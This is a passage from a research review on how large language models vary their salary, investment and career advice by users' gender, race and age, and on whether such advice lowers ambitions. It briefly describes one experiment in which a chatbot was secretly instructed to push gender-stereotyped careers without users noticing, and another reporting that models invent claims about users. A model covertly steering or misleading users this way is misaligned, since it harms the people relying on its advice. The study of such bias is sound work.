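| Cue | Aged 55 and over, compared with 35 to 54 | Women, compared with men | Black users, compared with White users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the system prompt | +$1,580 | −$772 | +$201 |
| Label in the user's message | +$2,155 | −$835 | +$701 |
| Real conversation | −$666 | −$43 | −$6 |
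| Model-written conversation | −$90 | −$29 | −$554 |
| Name in the system prompt | +$203 | −$56 | +$184 |
| Name in the user's message | −$4 | −$243 | +$75 |

Only the first three age differences are statistically significant at the study's 1% threshold, and they are not all in the same direction. An auditor who stated the user's age would conclude that the models favour workers over 55, while one who used real conversations would conclude that the models penalize those workers. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models assume older people have more experience. If so, the assumption is redundant, because the salary questions already state the user's experience.

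The $666 gap found with real conversations is less reliable than its statistical significance suggests. The roughly 10,500 answers for each age group came from only five conversations, and the researchers did not control their topics. A single conversation can change a salary by thousands of dollars, so one person's conversation about holiday plans could account for much of the gap.

Weeber and colleagues also report that answers to salary questions correlated above 0.98 across cues. Tonneau and colleagues found lower correlations, but they measured something different. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which keeps correlations high because well-paid jobs stay above badly paid ones whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer that the model gave without a cue, so their correlations are better evidence of the effect of identity.

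Labels exaggerated group differences more often than they hid them. Of 24 combinations of task and characteristic, 20 showed significant differences with labels in the user's message, nine with real conversations, and one with names in the system prompt. The safeguards that worried Shafiei and colleagues may still affect some models and tasks, but in these advice questions the models mostly seem to have changed their advice in response to a label. A study that finds a gap after "I am a woman" may therefore overstate the gap most women encounter.

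### What else a name signals

A first name can suggest religion and national origin as well as class and age. In the lists that Tonneau and colleagues took from earlier research, the distinctively White names include Shlomo, Niamh and Kacper, which suggest Jewish, Irish and Polish families. The distinctively Black names include Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa, and Hattie and Minnie, which suggest a woman born several generations ago. One list of Black women's names also includes Leticia and Noemi, which many Americans would take for Hispanic names.

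*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a bias test that replaces names with characteristics such as wrinkles, cites research showing that a name's demographic signal varies with language, culture and time, and that people don't always perceive a name as the researcher intended. There may be no good name cue for non-binary users. Weeber and colleagues used names that men and women share equally, but acknowledge that many non-binary people don't have such a name and many men and women do.

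Using many names doesn't help if the groups of names also differ consistently in another trait, for example if the women's names tend to belong to older people than the men's. Weeber and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the women's and men's names on age and ethnicity, but they did not match them on class.

A finding about "women" or "Black users" may therefore be a finding about a set of names, a sentence or a dialect. If a model suggests lower salaries to people who write in African American Vernacular English, they can lose money whether or not the model has identified them as Black. But hiding the user's race from the model would not help if it is responding to the dialect itself.

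### Which patterns survive a change of cue

The direction of the gender and ethnicity gaps in salary advice is not consistent across studies. Weeber and colleagues found that women got lower figures than men under all six cues, which would be unusual by chance, but none of the differences was significant. Kearney and colleagues found the opposite for Llama 3, and Tonneau and colleagues found gaps in both directions in each model they tested.

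The small size of the gaps is more consistent. In all the experiments that used real conversations, starting with Kearney and colleagues' approach, average salary differences between groups were in the hundreds of dollars. Stated age had a much larger effect. Users aged 55 and over who gave their age got $7,849 more than users under 35.

These results also help explain why first names mattered more in Born and colleagues' audit than in Cohen and colleagues'. The users here asked what salary to request for themselves, and the gaps were still small, so the detailed profiles now seem more likely to explain the difference. But the models also differed, and nobody has tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gap, on both the short and the detailed requests.

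Like the earlier salary audits, these studies limited the model's answers to a number or a yes or no, here on salary, health and legal questions. Small salary gaps are therefore not evidence that the rest of the advice is equal across groups.

### When memory turns a hint into a label

Memory can also change the type of cue a model receives. If a chatbot saves that a user is 58, a later salary question comes with a cue much closer to Weeber and colleagues' explicit label than to the cues in an ordinary conversation.

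Real memories often contain this kind of information. Dash, Wu and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They found names in the memories of 63% of participants, details of economic identity for 62% and details of social identity for 57%, in addition to the health information that Taheri and colleagues cite. One example memory combines a user's name with a fear of failure in major career decisions. A model that reads such an entry before every career question could easily become more cautious, although no study here has tested that.

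A chatbot may also store guesses about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for things such as a birthday gift, a letter of recommendation or a description of the person's home. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in the facts, including 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 35.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the unsupported claims were inventions rather than stereotypes. Some tasks, such as describing the person's home, practically required invention because three facts rarely provide enough information.

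In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues also had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine of the 12 models accumulated guesses at a roughly steady rate, and some almost never removed one. The pilot had only two personas, and the models had instructions to keep what they had already recorded. Dash and colleagues' data are more reassuring on this point, because 84% of the real ChatGPT memories came directly from what the user had said.

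Even when a model remembers a user accurately, those memories can affect its advice on unrelated questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on any characteristic of the user, but this helped only with the political questions. A user who wants salary advice that isn't influenced by budget worries they mentioned last month may do better to start a chat with memory switched off.

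## Studies built on questions that real people wrote

Neplenbroek and colleagues traced some of the differences in salary advice to what users had talked about earlier, but the researchers wrote the salary question and used the same one for everyone. Real users write their own questions. Suppose Claire asks a chatbot where to keep $20,000 safe, and Matthew asks how to make $20,000 grow. A model with no other information about them might sensibly suggest a savings account to Claire and a stock fund to Matthew. If the account earned 2% a year after inflation and the fund earned 6%, Claire would have about $36,000 after 30 years and Matthew about $115,000. An audit that swapped the names on either message would find no bias, because the difference in advice came from the questions.

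Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) measured this question effect in *AI Financial Advice* by collecting questions from real people and simulating what would happen to anyone who followed the answers for the rest of their life.

### Questions about money from 952 Americans

The researchers recruited 1,000 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person wrote three messages to an AI adviser. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options. The researchers dropped 48 people whose messages looked machine-written or didn't address the topic.

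The messages were short, with descriptions of the person's finances averaging 43 words. About a third of these descriptions contained no numbers, so the model often had to give advice without knowing what someone earned or owned. The people who wrote the messages were also answering a survey and couldn't reply to the model's answer, whereas a real user might add a forgotten debt or ask about a risk.

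Women and men gave about the same amount of information. Women's three messages totalled 98 words on average and men's 95, and roughly three-quarters of each group included a number. But men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places for cash, such as certificates of deposit and credit unions. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) lists "family", "grocery" and "loan" among the words women used more, and "portfolio", "strategy" and "crypto" among those men used more.

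### A lifetime of following the advice

To find out how following the advice would affect people's finances over time, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, one year at a time. Each year, the software picked the messages of a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced any figures for age, income and savings with the simulated person's. It sent the result to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time of the analysis. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the written advice into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulated person followed them exactly. The software then drew the year's pay, job losses and market returns at random, using patterns from American data, and included the new balances in the next year's request.

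In one example from the paper, a 25-year-old earning about $75,000 wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. The software assigned these messages to a simulated 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 and savings of $24,380. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investments of 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for diversified share funds.

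By economists' usual standards, this advice would improve on what most respondents were doing. A third of them held no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30 and owned shares, nearly all of them in diversified funds. But much of the improvement depends on following the advice perfectly for decades. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the average percentage of wealth in shares rose by only about five points.

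The advice was also too thrifty by the same standards. Simulated people who were employed in their early sixties had $2.1 million on average but spent only about $53,000 a year. Had they followed the researchers' economic model, they would have had $1.3 million and spent about $99,000. After losing a job, simulated people cut their spending by roughly half even though they had savings.

Choukhmane and colleagues got similar average results from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. They report the differences between groups only for GPT-5.2.

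### Whose questions led to less wealth

The researchers then reran the simulation twice, once with only women's messages and once with only men's. Pay, job losses and market returns were identical in both runs, so any difference had to come from the messages and GPT-5.2's answers to them. They made the same comparison for financial literacy and for experience with AI.

| Authors of the messages | Wealth at 60 | Percentage of wealth in shares, ages 22 to 60 | Accumulated saving |
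|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 points lower | Nearly identical |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points lower | Slightly higher |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Differed by 0.43 points | 4.32% lower |

The percentages appear to come from average log wealth, which gives less weight to the richest simulated lives. That would explain why 4.1% corresponds to $60,000 in one row and $46,000 in another.

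GPT-5.2 advised women and men to save about the same amount, so the gap in wealth comes mainly from how they invested it. In the simulation, shares earn on average 6.4 percentage points a year more than safe savings. Holding 2.94% less of one's wealth in shares therefore costs about $188 a year for every $100,000, which few people would notice, but the loss compounds over 38 years. The difference in living standards at the end is modest, because GPT-5.2 rarely told retired people to withdraw more than 4% of their savings in a year, and 4% of $60,000 is $2,400.

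"Lower financial literacy" is a broad category because it includes everyone who got at least one of five test questions wrong, or 598 of the 952 respondents. Blumberg reports that their messages conveyed less information about their finances. The difference was small on simple measures. Their messages averaged about 96 words, compared with 99 for people with perfect scores, and 75% contained a number, compared with 78%. What they asked may have mattered more. One said they knew very little about stocks and asked which ones to buy, while a respondent with a perfect score wanted to refine a strategy for trading futures. Trading futures is not the more prudent approach, so a high score on the test doesn't guarantee a better question.

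People without recent AI experience lost out mainly on saving. One of them, about to start a job at $20 an hour, asked how much they could spend freely while putting aside $200 a month, and where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. A model that answers this question as written will probably build a budget around $200, even if the person could comfortably save more. An experienced user told the model to act as a financial analyst with over 20 years' experience and asked how much they could keep adding to a portfolio. These questions are only illustrations that Choukhmane and colleagues chose, but they show how users can set a target in their question before the model gives any advice.

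Two features of the simulation make the exact dollar figures uncertain. The women's results came from 486 sets of messages, and only 16 of these supplied the questions for every simulated middle-income person in the oldest group of workers. A few unusual messages could therefore affect many simulated years. The simulated people also had no debts, and GPT-5 Mini had instructions to count debt repayments as spending. If a woman asked how to clear a credit card before investing, GPT-5.2 might have given her excellent advice that looked costly when a debt-free simulated person followed it. Because women wrote about debt more often, the simulation may overstate how much the advice they received would cost them.

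### Giving everyone the same question

Choukhmane and colleagues also tested a structured prompt that they wrote. It listed the person's age, job, income and account balances, stated what returns to expect, and told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in financial theory. With this prompt, the model used fewer round numbers, and its advice kept people's spending steadier after a job loss and told them to spend more of their savings in retirement. The investment advice changed little, and the model still rarely suggested rebalancing an existing portfolio.

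A standard form like this would remove the question effect, since everyone would ask the same thing, but it would also leave out much of what people wanted to tell their adviser. The structured prompt stated that every client was single, had no dependents and did not want to leave money to anyone. That would be wrong for many of the people who wrote about their families, and an adviser that relied on it could recommend investments that were too risky for them.

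### "I am a man" and "I am a woman"

The lifetime simulation shows that women's messages led to different advice, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would treat the same message from a man and a woman. To measure the effect of stated gender separately, Choukhmane and colleagues used the messages of the 83% of respondents whose messages did not reveal their gender. Each time the simulation used a respondent's messages, it randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman", so some women's messages were labeled as a man's and vice versa.

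The researchers analysed the answers with this regression, which covers the working years:

*Y* = *β*₁ × FemaleAuthor + *β*₂ × FemaleLabel + *δ* + *ε*

*Y* is the recommended one-year change in the percentage of the person's wealth held in diversified share funds. FemaleAuthor equals 1 if a woman wrote the messages and 0 if a man did. FemaleLabel equals 1 if the software added "I am a woman" and 0 if it added "I am a man". The term *δ* restricts the comparison to simulated people in the same category of age, income and employment, and *ε* is the remaining variation. The researchers estimated the question effect, *β*₁, at −0.96 percentage points and the label effect, *β*₂, at −0.54.

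The table gives the four possible combinations, relative to a man's messages with a male label.

| | "I am a man" | "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A man wrote the messages | 0 | −0.54 points |
| A woman wrote the messages | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

The question accounts for 0.96 of the 1.50 points, or 64%, and the label for the other 36%. Choukhmane and colleagues round these to two-thirds and one-third. Both effects are clearly different from zero, but their shares are less certain. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the label could plausibly account for anything from about a fifth to a half of the total. The equation also assumes that a label changes the advice by the same amount whoever wrote the messages.

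Women's messages led to 0.19 points less in individual stocks, cryptocurrency, gold and similar holdings, while the label had almost no effect. Neither the message nor the label had a statistically significant effect on saving.

Choukhmane and colleagues warn that this experiment does not show how much of the lifetime wealth gap comes from the questions and how much from the gender label. It measures the advice for a single year, and it adds a statement of gender that the people asking had not written. But MIT Sloan's summary of the research attributes about two-thirds of the wealth gap to the questions and the remaining third to the label. That split can't follow from the experiment, because most of the messages behind the $60,000 figure didn't state a gender for the model to react to. The questions probably explain most of that gap, and stating everyone's gender might widen it.

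The researchers repeated the experiment with "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White". Compared with the White label, the Black label raised the recommended percentage in diversified share funds by 0.03 points and the Asian label lowered it by 0.16 points, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The questions themselves had larger effects, with Black respondents' messages leading to recommendations 0.66 points higher than White respondents' messages did, and Asian respondents' messages to recommendations 0.65 points lower. These estimates come from roughly 100 Black and 60 Asian respondents, so another sample might give different results.

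Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models more strictly against differences by race than by gender. A name or a dialect might still change the advice, as Tonneau and colleagues found for salaries.

### One word changed in 33 models

The label effect on investment advice also appears in models other than GPT-5.2. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 models from five companies requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. The gap persisted across companies, model generations, and simpler and more complex models.

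Providing more information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. This fits the pattern in the pay audits, where Cohen and colleagues found no gender gap with detailed profiles. It may also help explain why the label effect was smaller in Choukhmane and colleagues' experiment, where respondents included some details of their circumstances in their messages. But the two teams used different models and asked for advice in different ways.

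The gap can disappear or reverse when profiles are very complete. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, an audit from May 2026, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented investors, five times each. The profiles included the investor's risk tolerance, goal, income and time horizon, and each model had to choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no detectable gender effect, while Claude Opus 4.7 recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men.

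Gender could still have had a small effect on GPT 5.5, because the audit could reliably detect only an odds ratio of about 1.5 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated ethnic groups differently. In one scenario, the estimated chance that it would recommend the riskiest portfolio was 37% for a White investor and 27% to 29% for Black, Hispanic and Asian investors with the same finances. A complete profile therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment, and few of Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents would have given one without being asked.

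### Caution or lowered ambition

Investing less in shares is less clearly a lowered ambition than asking for a smaller salary. Almost anyone would take a higher salary for the same job, but shares bring risk along with higher average returns. Under the assumptions in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, a share fund would lose more than a tenth of its value in roughly one year in six. Someone who may need the money next year, or who would panic and sell after a fall, can reasonably choose to invest less in shares.

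GPT-5.2 also responded sensibly to much of what people told it. When messages mentioned attitudes to risk, it recommended about two points less in shares. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving roughly ten percentage points less of their income, which is reasonable for someone who can't pay this month's bills. If women wrote about such concerns more often than men, part of the gap comes from good advice for different situations.

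But a cautious question doesn't show why the person is cautious. One woman may ask about certificates of deposit because she is buying a house next spring, and another because she has never thought of shares as something for people like her. Only the second woman's preference resembles the resignation that Sen described. The simulation matched people on age, income and employment status, but those traits can't distinguish these two women, who may have the same job and pay. Similarly, the respondents with lower financial literacy may have left shares out of their questions because they didn't know enough to ask about them, in which case the omission is weak evidence of what they wanted.

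GPT-5.2 often suggested options that people had not mentioned. It brought up high-yield savings accounts in 59% of its answers, although only 3.5% of respondents had mentioned them. The figures were 55% and 10% for bonds, and 84% and 6% for emergency funds and other accessible savings. But several of the most common additions were safe places for money, so a longer list of options did not necessarily correct for the caution in a person's question.

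The label effect is harder to defend as respect for a person's wishes, because "I am a woman" expresses no wish about investments. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may treat being a woman as a sign of lower risk tolerance or a less secure job, or may be reproducing stereotypes. Blumberg mentions women's longer lives as another possible explanation, but that seems a poor reason to hold fewer shares, since savings that have to last longer need more growth. Even if women are more cautious on average, the model is still guessing about the woman who asked. Choukhmane and colleagues think it should ideally tell users when it makes such a guess.

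Human advisers also treat men and women differently. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (2025) found that in 27,000 meetings at a large German bank, advisers gave women more self-serving advice than they gave men and were more likely to recommend the bank's expensive in-house funds to them. The advisers seem to have treated gender as a sign of how much a client knew about finance. A woman who got GPT-5.2's advice instead might hold slightly fewer shares than a man but pay lower fees than she would with a bank adviser, although no study here compares the two outcomes directly.

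### OpenAI's test with real chats and swapped names

An earlier OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and generated new answers as though the user had a different name. It used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The study covered six OpenAI models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé.

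Eloundou and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of answers and judge whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because John might also get the nursing suggestion by chance, they subtracted the rate at which answers reversed the stereotype. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across a random sample of English requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly.

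The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the approach is still in use. OpenAI included a first-person fairness evaluation in the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which describe each model's safety tests at release.

A low rate of harmful stereotypes doesn't rule out the gaps in financial advice, because a small shift in a number rarely looks like a stereotype. Suppose a model advises women to hold 1.8 percentage points less in shares than men on average, as Foltyn and Olsson found. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same messages five times, the recommended percentage typically varied by about 6.5 points (the median standard deviation). With that much variation, a woman would get a lower figure than a man in about 58 of 100 pairs and a higher one in about 42. A judge who saw 62% for Mary and 64% for John would have no reason to call either answer sexist. The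 measured rate of stereotypes could therefore be near zero even though women got lower figures on average.

The overall rate also averages across every kind of request. If 1% of requests were about careers or pay, and 8% of those produced a harmful stereotype, they would add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. Eloundou and colleagues partly addressed this by reporting results for separate tasks, but their 66 tasks covered only about a third of requests.

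They also had a method that could pick up small, consistent differences by searching thousands of answers for features that appeared more often for one group, such as simpler language. However, the features it found did not always match what human raters saw. For advice that contains a number, it would be simpler to compare the average figures between groups, as the salary audits did.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names also misses differences in what groups write about and how they write. A name-swapping test like OpenAI's, run on the messages in Choukhmane and colleagues' experiment, could not have detected the 0.96 points that came from the questions.

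## Whether lower advice leads to lower ambitions

The simulated people in Choukhmane and colleagues' experiment followed GPT-5.2's advice exactly, but real users can ignore a chatbot's advice or take only part of it. The audits recorded only what models recommended, so they can't show whether a woman who gets a lower salary figure then asks for less, or whether she comes to want less.

A fairly simple direct test would be to give job seekers chatbot advice with randomly chosen salary figures and record what each person asks an employer for. No published study appears to have done this. Two experiments on AI coaching are related. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) had people prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off using a purpose-built AI coach called Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. *Not My Truce* (2026) compared similar groups in a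 sample of 267 people. Both experiments compared kinds of coaching, so they can't show how a lower suggested figure would affect what people ask for.

### How far people follow a chatbot

The best measurement of how much AI advice changes a financial choice comes from *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Each participant then saw either a risky portfolio recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one recommended by GPT-4o, and could revise their own. Both models had used the same product information, and participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system. They could earn a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed.

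The researchers scored each participant's final choice on a scale from 0 (the cautious portfolio) to 1 (the risky one). People who had seen the risky portfolio scored 0.37 higher on average than those who had seen the cautious one, so their choices differed by about 37% as much as the advice did. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

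If the same fraction applied to the gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found in investment advice, advising women to put 1.8 percentage points less in share funds would lead them to hold about 0.7 points less. The fraction could easily be different for salaries. Everyone in the pension experiment had chosen a portfolio before seeing the advice, so they had a choice of their own to keep. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request may have no figure in mind, and might adopt the one it gives.

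*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) found that discussing a charitable donation with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much people chose to give, compared with discussing it with nobody. Researchers entered participants in a £97 lottery and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. But people have more reason to defer to advice about salaries, because a salary request depends partly on facts about the market that they may not know, while giving to charity depends largely on their values.

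Akbulut and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice, including on careers. In the other, by Landes and colleagues, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. The second result is reassuring about poorly justified advice, but a lower salary figure can come with a sensible justification. A woman who reads that $135,000 is a strong opening offer for her level of experience has no reason to find that justification weak.

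### Influence on career plans and opinions

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased chatbot changes the careers that people recommend. The study asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for an invented student, whose biography differed only in name and pronouns. Some wrote alone. Others worked with Llama 3.3 70B, which had secret instructions either to suggest careers that fit gender stereotypes or to rely only on the student's experience and skills.

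The researchers called an occupation stereotypical if more than 60% of its American workers were of the invented student's gender. Participants chose such an occupation in 71% of essays written with the biased chatbot, 45% of those written alone and 39% of those written with the neutral chatbot, though the last two did not differ significantly. For female students, 70% of essays written with the biased chatbot recommended a mostly female occupation, compared with 15% with the neutral one. No participant who used the biased chatbot reported noticing anything unusual.

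This is clear evidence that a chatbot can change career recommendations without the writer noticing. But Hossain and colleagues told the model to be biased, and the resulting stereotypes were much stronger than most of the differences in the audits. The participants were also planning someone else's career, and they may resist more when planning their own.

People sometimes change their plans after talking to a chatbot. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. This could mean that they lost confidence or that they discovered better options.

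An AI writing assistant can also influence its users' opinions. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had participants write about public issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' opinions in a later survey moved towards the position its suggestions supported. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The effect may not extend to salary requests, because people lose money by asking for less but not by changing their opinion on the death penalty.

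It is also unclear how long such influence lasts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. A temporary change could still matter if it came the day before a salary negotiation. It would be less likely to change what someone wants from a career, unless the advice was repeated or its results sustained the change.

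### What professionals tell women about careers

Better evidence on how advice affects ambition comes from research on human advisers. In *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2026) had real American college students send career questions to about 10,000 professionals in finance, management consulting, data science and law. They wrote the questions and randomly assigned a male or female student to contact each professional.

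When students asked about the pros and cons of a career, men and women were about equally likely to get a reply. But 6.7% of replies to men mentioned work-life balance, and the rate was 8.7 percentage points higher for women. The difference fell to 5.7 points when the researchers accounted for more characteristics of the students and professionals. Only 363 professionals answered this question, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Most of the comments about work-life balance were discouraging, such as warnings about long hours.

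The professionals were not simply giving women what they wanted. In a survey at the same university, women said they would spend 10% of a 15-minute conversation on work-life balance, and men said 14%. Gallen and Wasserman then asked more than 2,500 other professionals how they would divide such a conversation with an invented applicant. When the professionals learned that applicants like "Emily" ranked work-life balance near the bottom of their list, they recognized that she wanted to hear less about it, but they still planned to discuss the job's hours just as much.

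They did adjust for "Ethan", but in his case they were told that applicants like him ranked the topic near the top. The contrast may therefore arise partly because advisers are more willing to add a topic than to drop one. Gallen and Wasserman think many of the professionals were paternalistic, expecting women's priorities to change when they had children.

To measure the consequences, the researchers showed more than 400 students a description of management consulting. Half saw a version with a passage about the long hours and frequent travel, and the other half saw the same text without it. The passage affected women more than men. It lowered women's stated chance of attending a workshop on entering the field by nearly nine percentage points, or about 20%, and their stated chance of choosing a top firm over a smaller, lower-paying one by almost ten points.

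Gallen and Wasserman estimate that after seven conversations with professionals, the average woman would value such a job as though it paid 13.1% less, and the average man as though it paid 3.4% less. The figure for men would rise to 7.1% if they heard about work-life balance as often as women did. Much of the gap would remain, because women reacted more strongly to the same information.

This is the closest evidence that unequal career advice can lower women's interest in demanding jobs. It is harder to judge whether the advice makes them worse off, because the warnings about consulting were true. A woman who chose a smaller firm after learning about the travel may have made a better decision. But the men faced the same hours and heard less about them. The advice that Born and colleagues found in language models differed from these warnings because it put flexible work high on women's lists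 without describing any particular job as too demanding.

### A suggested salary on a hiring platform

There is also good evidence that lower requests lead to lower offers. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) studied Hired.com, a recruitment website for well-paid American technology workers. Candidates had to state the salary they wanted, and companies made initial offers based on that figure and the candidate's résumé. Among more than 110,000 candidates, women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, or $3,830 a year on average. Companies' initial offers to women were 2.2% lower, and final offers were 1.4% lower. These gaps essentially disappeared among candidates who had asked for the same salary.

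In mid-2018, the website began filling in the previously blank salary box for some candidates with the median initial offer to people with the same job title, location and experience. Among software engineers in San Francisco, the salaries women requested rose by 3.2% and men's requests barely changed, which eliminated the gap. The initial salaries offered to women rose by 2.6%, and women received no fewer offers. Too few of these candidates were hired to establish whether final pay became equal, although the estimates suggest it did.

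Roussille compared candidates before and after the change, so another event at the same time could have affected the results. That seems unlikely, because the gap closed abruptly and the candidates' characteristics stayed about the same. Across groups of candidates, a 1% increase in requests raised initial offers by about 0.91%. The proportional effect might be smaller for a larger increase, or for one woman who raised her request on her own.

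Salary information doesn't always help women. In an earlier test, described in the World Economic Forum's *Sharing salary data would help close the gender gap, right?* (2017), Hired showed candidates a salary range for their skills and experience. Women tended to place themselves in the lower half and men in the upper half, and the gender gap widened. A single figure leaves people less room to undervalue themselves because they don't have to decide where they belong in a range.

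More than 80% of candidates on Hired were men, so the suggested median showed women roughly what men were being offered. A chatbot that gives a woman a lower figure because of her name could instead create a gap where none existed, if she relies on that figure as these candidates seem to have relied on the median. Nobody has tested this, but Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get. Roussille describes a laboratory example in which women initially asked for a smaller share of $20 than men did, but asked for the same amount once they learned what other players had requested.

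### How low aspirations can sustain themselves

People can ask for less without wanting less. Roussille's evidence suggests that many women had underestimated the market rate, and they raised their requests once they saw a better figure. Their ambitions may have stayed the same throughout. Lower advice would produce adaptive preferences only if something kept the lower goal in place after the conversation.

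In *The Capacity to Aspire* (2004), the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai compared aspiring to navigating. He argued that richer people have more chances to try things and to hear from others who have tried them, so they learn how one step leads to another, such as how an internship leads to a job. Poorer people also want good lives but get less practice at finding routes to them. On this account, leaving consulting out of a list of suggestions could affect a poorer user's ambitions long after the conversation.

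Dalton, Ghosal and Mani (2016) developed a mathematical model of how low aspirations persist, in *Poverty and Aspirations Failure*. Its core can be simplified to two equations:

*w* = *w*₀ × (1 + *e*)

*g* = *w*

Here *w*₀ is a person's initial wealth, *e* is effort, *w* is final wealth and *g* is the wealth the person aspires to. The first equation means that the same effort earns more for someone who starts with more. The second means that aspirations settle at the wealth a person actually reaches. People choose their effort by weighing how hard it is against their final wealth and how that wealth compares with their aspiration. They mistakenly treat the aspiration as fixed, when succeeding would raise it.

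A numerical example shows how this creates a trap. Suppose effort increases a person's wealth by half but takes away three units of satisfaction. Each unit of wealth adds one unit of satisfaction up to the person's aspiration, but only 0.2 beyond it. Each unit by which wealth falls short of the aspiration subtracts a further 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the satisfaction rule is simpler than the one in the original model.

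| Initial wealth and aspiration | Satisfaction without effort | Satisfaction with effort |
|---|---|---|
| Has 10, aspires to 10 | 10 | 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 |
| Has 10, aspires to 15 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 15 − 3 = 12 |
| Has 40, aspires to 40 | 40 | 40 + 4 − 3 = 41 |

The person who has 10 and aspires to 10 makes no effort, stays at 10 and keeps aspiring to 10. With an aspiration of 15, the same person would make the effort, reach 15 and be more satisfied. The richer person escapes this trap even with a low aspiration, because the same effort brings in 20 units instead of five. Dalton, Ghosal and Mani similarly conclude that poverty makes the trap worse even though rich and poor people have the same preferences and the same bias.

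Raising aspirations is enough only if effort brings a large enough gain. Suppose discrimination reduces the poorer person's gain from effort from five units to two. With an aspiration of 12, making the effort gives a satisfaction of 9, and doing nothing gives 9.6. The person still does nothing, and is less satisfied than with the original aspiration of 10. A chatbot that told everyone to aim higher would not help in this case.

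In a newer model, from *Disadvantage and Beliefs* (Dalton, Ghosal and Turchet, 2026), people can learn how well effort pays only by making an effort. Similarly, a woman who never asks for company shares won't find out that her employer would have agreed. The theory seems most relevant to users who are poor or just starting out, since a manager earning $140,000 who asks for $5,000 too little loses money but is not in a poverty trap.

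### The proposed loop, step by step

For unequal advice to become part of a self-reinforcing loop, each of the following steps has to happen.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model learns group averages from its training data and uses them in advice | Plausible, but Born and colleagues could not trace the differences they found to training data |
| The model recommends a lower salary or different goals to a woman | Strong for some models and short requests, but inconsistent across studies |
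| She asks for less or chooses a different goal | No direct test. Experiments on pensions and career essays show partial influence |
| She gets less | Good for initial offers on one hiring platform, weaker for final pay |
| She comes to want less | Mostly theory. No study has followed chatbot users for long enough |
| Her pay and choices become data from which later models learn | No test |

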